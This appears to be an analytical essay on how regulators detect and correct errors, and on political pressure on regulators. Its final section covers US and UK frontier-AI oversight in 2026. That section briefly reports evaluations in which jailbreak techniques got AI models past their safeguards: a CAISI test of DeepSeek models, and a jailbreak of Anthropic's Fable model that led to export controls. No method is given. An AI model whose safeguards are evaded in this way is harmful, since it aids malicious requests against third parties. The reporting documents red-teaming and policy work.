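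Pandering also becomes less attractive if voters may learn the truth before the election. In the example with G = 10 and R = 20, a 32 per cent chance of this is enough to make the mayor keep the safe bridge open, provided voters could also learn that a closure was needless. But they may never discover that a closed bridge would have stood. If they can learn the truth only when she keeps the bridge open, the chance must exceed about 63 per cent.

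An appointed regulator is like one of Maskin and Tirole's judges, who do not face reelection, until her overseer threatens her budget. If frightened voters demand needlessly strict rules and the overseer makes her adopt them, the election has caused the kind of error it was supposed to correct. Cooper and Kovacic see little hope in laws that keep regulators from making bad choices, because the legislators who write them depend on the same voters.

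### Electing the regulator

Some American states let voters elect the officials who regulate electricity prices. Fourteen did so in 1960 and eleven in 1997. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) explains why electing regulators can make a difference, even though a governor who appoints them also wants consumers' votes.

In a hypothetical electorate of 100, 95 voters would like cheaper electricity but choose a governor for his policy on schools. The other 5 work for the utility or own its shares, and they vote on electricity alone. A candidate for governor who promises regulators friendly to the utility gains up to 5 votes and loses none. If voters elect the regulator on a separate ballot, a candidate who favors the utility gets 5 votes and her opponent gets 95. Separate elections fix the third step in the chain, where voters have to weigh a regulator's error against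 every other issue.

Besley and Coate compared 40 states that did not change how they chose regulators between 1960 and 1997. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) reports that households paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 prices, where voters elected the regulators. Elected regulators were also less likely to let changes in costs affect prices. Other researchers found that states with elected regulators had lower telephone rates, and that electricity companies there had worse credit ratings, which suggests smaller profits.

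The states did not choose at random whether to elect or appoint their regulators, so some other difference between the states may explain the gap in prices. Besley acknowledges this, and adds that consumer groups are more active where politicians appoint the regulators. If those groups have any success, they would tend to narrow the gap.

Low electricity prices may also hurt consumers later, because a utility that expects them has less reason to invest in its network. Besley and Coate found more power cuts in states with elected regulators, which Besley treats as suggestive evidence of lower investment. Voters see the price every month, but a neglected power line may not fail until another regulator has taken over. Elections may have corrected a bias in favour of the utility's shareholders and introduced one against future customers. Nobody has shown whether the savings outweigh the cost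 of the extra power cuts.

### Complaints as alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered a different defence of political control in 1984. Critics complained that Congress rarely inspected the agencies it was supposed to oversee. McCubbins and Schwartz compared such inspections to police patrols, which spend much of their time on streets where nothing is wrong. They argued that legislators do better to install "fire alarms" by giving citizens and organised groups the right to see an agency's records, comment on its proposals and challenge it in court. Legislators can then act when somebody complains.

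This makes the voter's task much easier. She does not have to read the electricity regulator's decisions if a consumer group reads them and tells her representative about a bad one. The representative can look into it without waiting for an election and claim credit for helping. As Weingast and Moran's account of the FTC also shows, a shortage of hearings does not prove neglect.

But people complain only if they know somebody has harmed them. Patients who would have benefited from a medicine may not know that it is waiting for approval, and people who live near a badly inspected chemical plant may see no reason to complain until it explodes. A utility can also afford to complain far more effectively than its customers.

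A complaint may also be wrong. Firms object to good rules as well as bad ones, and a legislator may care more about who is complaining than about whether the complaint is right. Rival groups can expose each other's exaggerations, but only if each side has someone to speak for it.

### Which errors voters can correct

Voters have the best chance of correcting an error when they can see it before they vote and can trace it to a particular politician. An excessive electricity price set by an elected regulator meets these conditions, as did the failed rescue after Hurricane Katrina. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief for the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early television and newspaper coverage of the rescue had already convinced voters that the administration was incompetent, though the Iraq war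 and the financial crisis also hurt the party.

A policy that voters can easily see may still be a bad one. Airport security is easy to see, for example, but Healy and Malhotra suggest that politicians may have spent too much on it after September 2001. If most voters share a regulator's mistake, they will reward the politician who oversees her for letting it continue.

Gradual neglect is the hardest error for voters to correct, because each politician can leave the consequences to a successor. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on New Orleans's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978, but it postponed completion to 1991 and later to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck, although Americans had voted in ten presidential elections since the 1965 hurricane.

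## How regulators find out that they were wrong, and whether their errors last longer

A regulator can also learn about her mistakes from people who are neither customers nor voters. A colleague may argue against her plan, a judge may overturn her rule, or an economist may study its effects years later. Cooper and Kovacic's fourth premise is that nothing corrects regulators' errors as well as competition corrects firms' errors. Whether that is true depends on how much these people can find out and how soon.

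### Objections from inside the agency

Cooper and Kovacic suggest that an agency considering a case should have some of its own staff act as defence counsel. While the investigators write their recommendation, this "B-Team" writes a memorandum with the best arguments against it, and the two teams may then argue the case in a mock trial. The B-Team will probably be biased too, but in the opposite direction. The head of the agency hears both accounts before settling on either, which should weaken the confirmation bias that comes from first reading the request to investigate.

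The evidence for B-Teams is indirect, because it doesn't come from studies of regulators. Cooper and Kovacic cite research in which outside directors tempered the optimism of a company's managers, and experiments in which litigants judged their chances more realistically after considering the other side's case. A B-Team also does little about political pressure, because an official who already knows her case is weak, and wants it for the headlines, learns nothing from a memorandum about its weaknesses.

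The FTC's Bureau of Economics gives the commissioners its own recommendation, separate from that of the lawyers who investigated. Cooper and Kovacic think that the economists' attention to consumer welfare helps correct the lawyers' view of the case, though less so in an agency where economists work under the lawyers. They also expect a board whose members start from different opinions to be less prone to bias than a single administrator, but slower to decide.

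### Review by the White House and the courts

In the United States, the president's Office of Management and Budget reviews many proposed rules before agencies can issue them, but not decisions to bring a case. Its staff can spot a rule whose predicted costs exceed its predicted benefits, but they can't yet see the rule's actual effects. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behavioural Government* (2018) points out that regulators rarely check what existing rules did. They do hear from legislators and interested parties, who may have reasons to exaggerate.

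The office also works for the president. Rachlinski and Farina, whom Cooper and Kovacic cite, regard its review as a way of making agencies follow his political agenda. Its power to stop bad rules also lets it stop a good rule because it would annoy voters the president needs.

Federal judges do not depend on the next election in this way. An agency making a rule must invite public comments, consider serious objections and show how the rule follows from the evidence. In 2011, for example, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed its economic effects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says these steps make it harder for an agency to act quickly on a scare. They also delay rules that the public badly needs.

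Judges mostly check whether an agency obeyed the law and considered the evidence, and leave the wisdom of the policy to the agency. Since 2024, federal judges have also decided for themselves what unclear laws mean, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, but this does not test whether a rule works. Judges hear only disputes that somebody has the money and the legal right to bring. Cooper and Kovacic also suspect that judges are especially prone to confirmation bias, because they publish their opinions and may read later evidence as support for what they wrote.

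### Studying past mergers

FTC economists have studied the effects of completed mergers since 1984. They usually compare prices before and after a merger with prices at similar companies that did not merge. According to *Economics at the FTC*, by Farrell, Pautler and Vita, this work has ranged from reports based on interviews to rigorous statistical analysis of prices.

The best-known of these studies came after the FTC and the Department of Justice had tried to stop a series of hospital mergers and lost every case in court. Project DISCO's *FTC Hearings #13* counts eight losses, while others count seven. Judges had often reasoned that, because some patients already travelled to distant hospitals, a merged hospital would lose many more if it raised its prices. In 2002 Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, asked his staff to study the effects of past hospital mergers. Using data from hospitals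 and insurers, they estimated the effects of four mergers that had gone ahead. Prices had risen sharply after some of the mergers, but not all of them.

An FTC speech credits the project with a crucial role in reviving the agency's work on hospital mergers. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the FTC challenged 13 such mergers from 2008 to 2018. That count doesn't measure the effect of the challenges. To estimate it, someone would have to work out what patients and insurers would have paid if the hospitals had merged.

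This success is also a fairly easy test of whether a regulator can learn that she was wrong, because the FTC had wanted to stop hospital mergers and its study found evidence that the judges had been too lenient about them. An agency can accept a study that proves it right more easily than one that gives it reason to drop a favourite policy.

Merger studies are also better at detecting too little intervention than too much, which is the error that Cooper and Kovacic suspected antitrust officials of making. If the FTC approves a harmful merger, economists can measure the higher prices, but if it blocks a harmless one, they have no merged company to study. The exception is when a judge allows a merger that the agency opposed, because economists can then check the agency's prediction.

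The correction was slow as well. One of the four mergers, between two hospital companies near Chicago, took place in 2000. The FTC brought its case in 2004 and ruled in 2007 that the merger had raised prices. By then it thought separating the hospitals would be too costly, so it only ordered them to negotiate separately with insurers. The full set of studies appeared in a journal in 2011.

### Accident investigators

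A regulator who investigates an explosion at a chemical plant may discover that her own inspectors were partly to blame. Congress has therefore given some investigations to bodies that do not regulate. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical disasters and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone.

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board criticised both BP and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety, which it said had carried out too few thorough inspections of refineries. In 2007 the regulator began a national programme of refinery inspections. It is hard to tell whether the programme prevented explosions, because if a disaster of this size happens once in ten years on average, there is a 37 per cent chance of a decade without one even if nobody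 improves anything.

Investigators can expose a lax rule or a missed inspection, but usually only after somebody has died. Nothing prompts them to investigate when overly strict rules keep a safe plant from opening.

### Rewarding outcomes

In the examples so far, nobody loses anything by ignoring the findings. Cooper and Kovacic want agencies to spend more on studying their past decisions, and they want overseers to base budgets, hearings and praise on the results instead of the number of cases. They also favour longer terms of office, because a regulator who is still in office when a policy fails cannot easily deny her part in it. These changes would give a regulator who cares mainly about her career a reason to serve the public well.

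It is hard to separate the effect of a regulator's decision from everything else that happened. Suppose a lenient merger policy raises prices by 3 per cent on average, but the price in any one market typically drifts up or down by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons. Averaging the results of n mergers reduces the typical drift to 10/√n per cent. For the 3 per cent effect to be twice as large as the remaining drift, an economist needs about 44 mergers. With only four, the average rise would have to be at least 10 per cent to meet the same standard.

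Evidence on whether a regulator's decision was right can also take years to gather. An FTC commissioner's term is seven years. If she approves a merger in her third year, economists might need two years of prices after the merger and another two years to finish their study. The results would then come out as her term ends.

Price is also one of the easier outcomes to measure. A presentation at an FTC hearing described the evidence on how mergers affect quality and other non-price outcomes as quite mixed. Economic theory doesn't clearly predict whether market power makes quality better or worse, and researchers can measure the quality of a hospital or a smartphone in many ways. A researcher who tries enough of them may find one that supports the answer she wanted, and she has more reason to look for it if her agency's budget depends on that answer.

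People can also agree on the facts and disagree about the benefit. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports a study of American fuel economy standards in which 87 per cent of the estimated benefits came from correcting drivers' supposed mistakes about fuel costs. An evaluator can measure how much fuel the cars saved, but that doesn't show whether the drivers had been making a mistake or had simply preferred a roomier car.

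A regulator whose budget depends on one outcome may neglect others, as elected electricity regulators may have neglected the network while they kept prices low.

### Independence and the rulings of June 2026

A long term of office is of little use if the overseer can dismiss the regulator in her second year. Legislators have therefore often made regulators independent by fixing their terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. Independence protects a regulator from pressure, including pressure from people who are right to object. Suppose that the best policy is 20, that she sincerely believes it is 70, and that her overseer wants 30 for reasons of his own. In Cooper and Kovacic's model, with θ at 0.6 and φ at 1, she chooses 54, but if she is fully independent, she chooses 70.

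Making regulators independent became much harder in the United States in 2026. In March 2025, President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also dismissed Democrats from other agencies, including some that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products.

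On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president. They held that the Constitution gives him control of everyone who exercises executive power, and that an agency that makes rules, investigates companies and sues them exercises that power. They overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of independent agencies.

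Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, also argued that when one president is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that officials the president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress. Weingast and Moran's history of the FTC supports this point, since the agency's choice of cases followed the views of a few senators.

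Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote for the three dissenters, replied that the president already had plenty of influence over the FTC. He chose its chair, could shape its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties, and the agency's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She feared that unlimited power to dismiss commissioners would let presidents reward their allies and punish their opponents, and argued that it would also undermine Congress's other safeguards. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to come from the same party, but a president can dismiss the others and leave their seats empty. Cooper and Kovacic's hopes for mixed boards and longer terms now depend largely on the president's restraint.

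Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, worried about the result. Congress had let these agencies write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all three powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company that had displeased the president might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from another. He also noted that the president had extended White House review of major rules to many independent agencies in 2025.

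Whether the ruling leads to better policy depends on what the president wants. A regulator who knew that the best policy was 20 chose 30 when her equally powerful overseers wanted 80 and 10. If the president is the one who wants 80, and the ruling raises his φ from 0.5 to 3, she chooses 55. If he is the one who wants 10, the same increase moves her choice from 30 to the best policy, 20.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. The president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while the lawsuit continues, because the president had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether the allegation was true or serious enough to justify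 dismissal, and he may try again.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, argued that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The founders had kept that bank out of the president's control so that politicians could not manipulate the currency. He also said that pressure could work without a dismissal, because if any alleged misstep were enough to remove a governor, she would have that in mind when she voted on interest rates.

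The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and that Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection if he had reached the question. It also suggests that the Court might look for similar bodies from the founding era when it considers other agencies. Under that test, an agency's claim to independence would depend on its resemblance to a founding-era body, which has little to do with how well anyone can detect its errors.

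A better practical reason to treat the Federal Reserve and the FTC differently is that the Fed's mistakes are easier to see. The Fed has a public inflation target, and government statisticians report prices every month, so people can see when it misses the target even though they cannot dismiss its officials. In 2021 those officials expected a rise in inflation to pass quickly. The monthly figures kept showing otherwise, and in March 2022, about a year after inflation had passed the 2 per cent target, the Fed began to raise interest rates. Nobody can judge the FTC by a single number like this, so independence would do more to hide its mistakes.

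The rulings may also affect accident investigators. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies likely to lose their protection from dismissal. But the board's position is unsettled, because Roberts distinguished the power to take people to court from powers to investigate and inform, which may not be executive. If the president can dismiss the board's members, they may hesitate to blame a regulator he also controls.

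### The half-life of an error

How long an error lasts depends on how often the person making it gets feedback and on how much she corrects each time. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. If each round of feedback removes 10 per cent of an error, the share that remains after n rounds is 0.9ⁿ. It falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6.

| Time between rounds | Time until half the error has gone |
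|---|---|
| One month | 6.6 months |
| One year | 6.6 years |
| Three years | About 20 years |
| No feedback | Never |

A firm that learns from its sales every month halves its error in under seven months. A regulator who receives one good study every three years, and removes the same share of her error each time, takes about 20 years to halve hers. To keep up with the firm, she would have to remove almost 98 per cent of her error with each study, because the firm corrects itself 36 times in those three years.

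More frequent feedback helps only if it discourages errors. If each round rewards an error and makes it 10 per cent larger, the error doubles after about 7.3 rounds, so monthly feedback does more damage than a report every three years. Reckless mortgage lenders got this kind of feedback while house prices were rising, and a regulator gets it when her overseer praises her for bringing needless cases.

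### Airline fares and leaded petrol

Some errors in regulation and business have lasted much longer than these calculations suggest. Two of the best-known American examples are the government's control of airline fares and the sale of leaded petrol.

| | Airline price control | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1938 | 1923 |
| Ended | 1978 | 1996 |
| Duration | 40 years | 73 years |
| Who gained | Established airlines | Its makers, and drivers who wanted cheap fuel |
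| Who paid | Passengers | Everyone who breathed the fumes |

From 1938, federal regulators decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which soon took over this work, admitted no new major airline in four decades. The board did not control flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. In 1965 Michael Levine pointed out that flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost about half as much as a flight of similar length between Boston and Washington.

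The difference did not become a political issue for another ten years, when Senator Edward Kennedy led hearings. President Carter then put Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, in charge of the board. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that travellers gained about $6 billion a year, in 1977 dollars.

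This fits Cooper and Kovacic's account of regulators who go on doing harm because nobody makes them stop. But political overseers did end the policy, and closed the agency. The policy may not have been purely a mistake, either. Stigler explained the barriers to new airlines as a benefit to existing ones, and if he was right, some of the people who kept the barriers in place knew they were protecting those airlines. The policy may also have made more sense in 1938, when the industry was young, in which case the error lasted less than 40 years.

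Leaded petrol was a commercial success. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and filling stations began selling leaded petrol two years later. In 1924 several workers who handled the compound died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it asked for further research. The industry paid for much of that research for decades afterwards.

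Competition gave sellers no reason to stop adding lead to petrol. The driver got a smoother engine at a low price, while the lead went into the air for everyone to breathe. A refiner who left it out would have had to make petrol of the same quality by more expensive methods. In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency began to restrict lead, and new cars began to need unleaded fuel. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

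Selling leaded petrol was not a commercial mistake, so Cooper and Kovacic could fairly say that it is not an example of firm bias. People deciding whether to trust a market or a regulator would still count it against the market. They should also count it partly against regulators, because public officials examined the danger in the 1920s and then left the product on sale for half a century.

### Which errors last longer

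Two famous cases can't show whether regulators' errors usually last longer than markets' errors, because the impression depends on which cases are chosen. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe, angered its customers and brought the old one back after 79 days. Comparing this with airline price control makes Cooper and Kovacic seem right that regulators' errors last longer, but comparing leaded petrol with the Federal Reserve's mistake of 2021 makes them seem wrong.

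No study seems to have directly compared how long firms' and regulators' errors last. Doraszelski and colleagues timed how long electricity companies took to learn to bid, and Agarwal and colleagues compared bank examiners with each other, but neither study compared firms with regulators. Forecasting offers a closer comparison, because researchers can check public and private forecasts against the same result. Christina Romer and David Romer found in 2000 that the Federal Reserve's staff had predicted inflation more accurately than commercial forecasters. But they measured accuracy rather than how quickly forecasters abandon a mistake, and forecasting inflation is different from regulating.

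A proper test would need a sample of wrong decisions by firms and regulators, with the dates when good evidence against each one appeared and when somebody reversed it. The sample would have to include decisions that nobody has reversed yet, or it would leave out the most persistent errors. The researchers would also have to find errors that nobody had noticed, which may be impossible. If regulators' errors are harder to see, as Cooper and Kovacic believe, a sample of known errors will make regulators look better than they are.

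Until somebody does this, the claim is most convincing for errors that soon cost a firm its own money in a competitive market. A baker who puts too much salt in her bread will probably correct it or lose her shop before an official who is delaying a useful medicine discovers the error, since no investigator examines the deaths of patients who were waiting for it.

The claim is weakest when a firm profits from harming people who are neither its customers nor its owners. The market may never correct that harm, so even a slow regulator would act sooner. When disasters are rare and losses come late, neither markets nor regulators have much of an advantage. Before 2008, mortgage lenders and the officials who supervised them could both mistake several quiet years for safety. A regulator who gets frequent, reliable figures can sometimes correct its errors faster than a market does. The Federal Reserve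 changed course in about a year, whereas the electricity companies took three and a half to four years to settle on sensible bids.

Cooper and Kovacic were responding partly to scholars who argued that companies overestimate their chances of breaking into a new market, and that antitrust officials should therefore rely less on new entrants to restore competition. Cooper and Kovacic's claim is fairly strong here, because a company that makes this mistake loses its own money. The claim gives much less support to critics of a refinery or fuel regulator, because the firms' neighbours bear much of the harm the regulator is trying to prevent.

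## Political pressure on the agencies that oversee frontier AI

An AI model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never bought it. Competition gives its maker little reason to protect them, so, as with a refinery, their protection depends largely on public officials. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build the most capable general AI models. Some of the agencies that oversee these companies can only test a model and report what they find, while others can restrict the model or penalise its maker.

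### Who can test and who can punish

| Body | What it can do | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the US Commerce Department | Test models that developers agree to submit | Commerce secretary and president |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Test models that developers agree to submit | Technology secretary and prime minister |
| Commerce Department's export-control officials | Forbid a company to give foreigners access to a model without a licence | President |
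| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | President and Congress |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, restrict them and seek fines | European Commission |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | Depends on the state; California collects reports of serious incidents and can sue for penalties | Governors, legislatures and, for attorneys general, voters |

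CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. For most of 2026 it was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to act on its findings. UK AISI has no enforcement power either.

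The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one.

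Political pressure affects regulators and evaluators differently. A regulator who can impose fines may influence companies even if she says little in public. An evaluator has only information to offer, so an overseer can take away most of her influence by stopping her from publishing it, without changing a law or cutting her budget.

### How the White House reined in CAISI

The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for national security risks and assessing foreign models.

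That autumn CAISI compared American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in one test, when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

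The results may be accurate, but they suited Lutnick, and the president's AI plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. An overseer can shape what the public learns by choosing which products an evaluator reports on, even if he never changes a result.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, but the White House made him resign after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with the company. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance.

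To guard against capture, the White House could have kept Burns and barred him from tests of Anthropic's models, where a former employee might go easy on old colleagues. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had held senior posts in the first Trump administration, now knew how quickly a director could lose the job.

In May CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and then the announcement disappeared from its website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials ordered the announcement removed while they completed an executive order on AI.

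President Trump signed that order in early June. It asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the same story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The story relies on unnamed sources. Some of them saw a dispute over authority, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing and other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

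Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computers could help an attacker, but CAISI could leave out the dangerous details. The halt on publishing was supposed to be temporary, yet CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August and then kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even confirm that one took place.

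Cooper and Kovacic expected overseers to want visible activity, but in this case officials wanted less of it. Both can be true if overseers want only the outputs that help them. A report that Chinese models are unsafe supports the claim that America is ahead. If a report found a new American model dangerous, someone would have to explain why it is on sale.

Fall resigned in July, after three months, and the administration did not say why. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House had just left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director. The centre took its current name after the president announced on 29 September that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence".

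On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. If the account is right, outsiders will find it hard to check what the office asks for, because an informal arrangement need not leave a public record.

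In Cooper and Kovacic's model, φ, the overseer's power to punish, is very high for whoever runs CAISI. The White House removed one director within days, and no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. It is harder to say what the overseer wants. According to the president's website, America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win, which suggests a preference for light rules, but Cairncross and his allies wanted closer scrutiny of powerful models.

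### Does it help to be close to the president?

Some critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and crowds out concerns such as privacy and civil rights. Others think working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

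Britain gives the second view some support. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models in the summer listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The comparison is rough, because the companies choose what to put in these documents, but it suggests that an evaluator can work closely with politicians and still have its findings reach the public.

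CAISI's problem may be that it lacks permission to publish, not that it is too close to politicians. Signs that closeness is helping would be new published assessments, a larger budget, and model releases that companies or officials changed because of its tests. A report seen only by a White House office might also prevent harm, but the public would have to take that on trust.

CAISI needs more money. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argues that it has the right focus but too little capacity. Published comparisons of its budget with that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

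Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, brings the annual total to $15 million. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. At $1.33 to the pound, that is $88 million, nearly nine times what Congress provides and nearly six times the total with the loan. The column also mentions £240 million that UK AISI received in 2025. That would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so comparing it with a single year of American funding would be misleading.

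### Two models withdrawn and restored

In June the administration pressed a regulator with real powers, first to restrict Anthropic and then to relent. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

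Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Treasury Secretary Bessent met Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, to decide what to do. Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem.

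The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

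On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these and future models. The last promise gave the administration some influence over models that had not yet been built.

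CAISI was the obvious agency to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that Fall was briefed on what it could do. The tests apparently had little effect on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to "a war of influence" among senior officials and business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

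The administration and Anthropic disagree about who made the mistake. A senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak (quoted by Zvi in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*).

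Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just very hawkish about security. Officials were worried about more than one developer, since the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and the company delayed the full launch. But they could still have been harsher with a company they disliked, and if Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, Commerce would need to explain why it did not act against those models.

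Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Commerce official believes throughout June that the right strictness for Fable is 40. The White House first wants 90, then wants 20 after the calls and complaints. If θ, the weight the official gives to the public good, is 0.6 and φ is 3, her policy falls from 73 to 27. If φ is only 0.5, it falls from 52.5 to 35. A powerful overseer who changes his mind can cause large swings in policy even when the regulator's own judgment stays the same.

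The official may also have changed her mind, because Anthropic and the government spent those weeks working on the risks. If so, lifting the controls after 18 days was a very fast correction. The public cannot tell, because the government has not published an assessment of how serious the jailbreak was or what Anthropic did about it.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that the companies promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into other systems. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax",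 praised this as "tremendous self-policing". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and two other officials. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

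Promoting an industry can conflict with regulating its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power. Critics argued that its promotional role weakened its safety regulation, and Congress split the agency in 1974.

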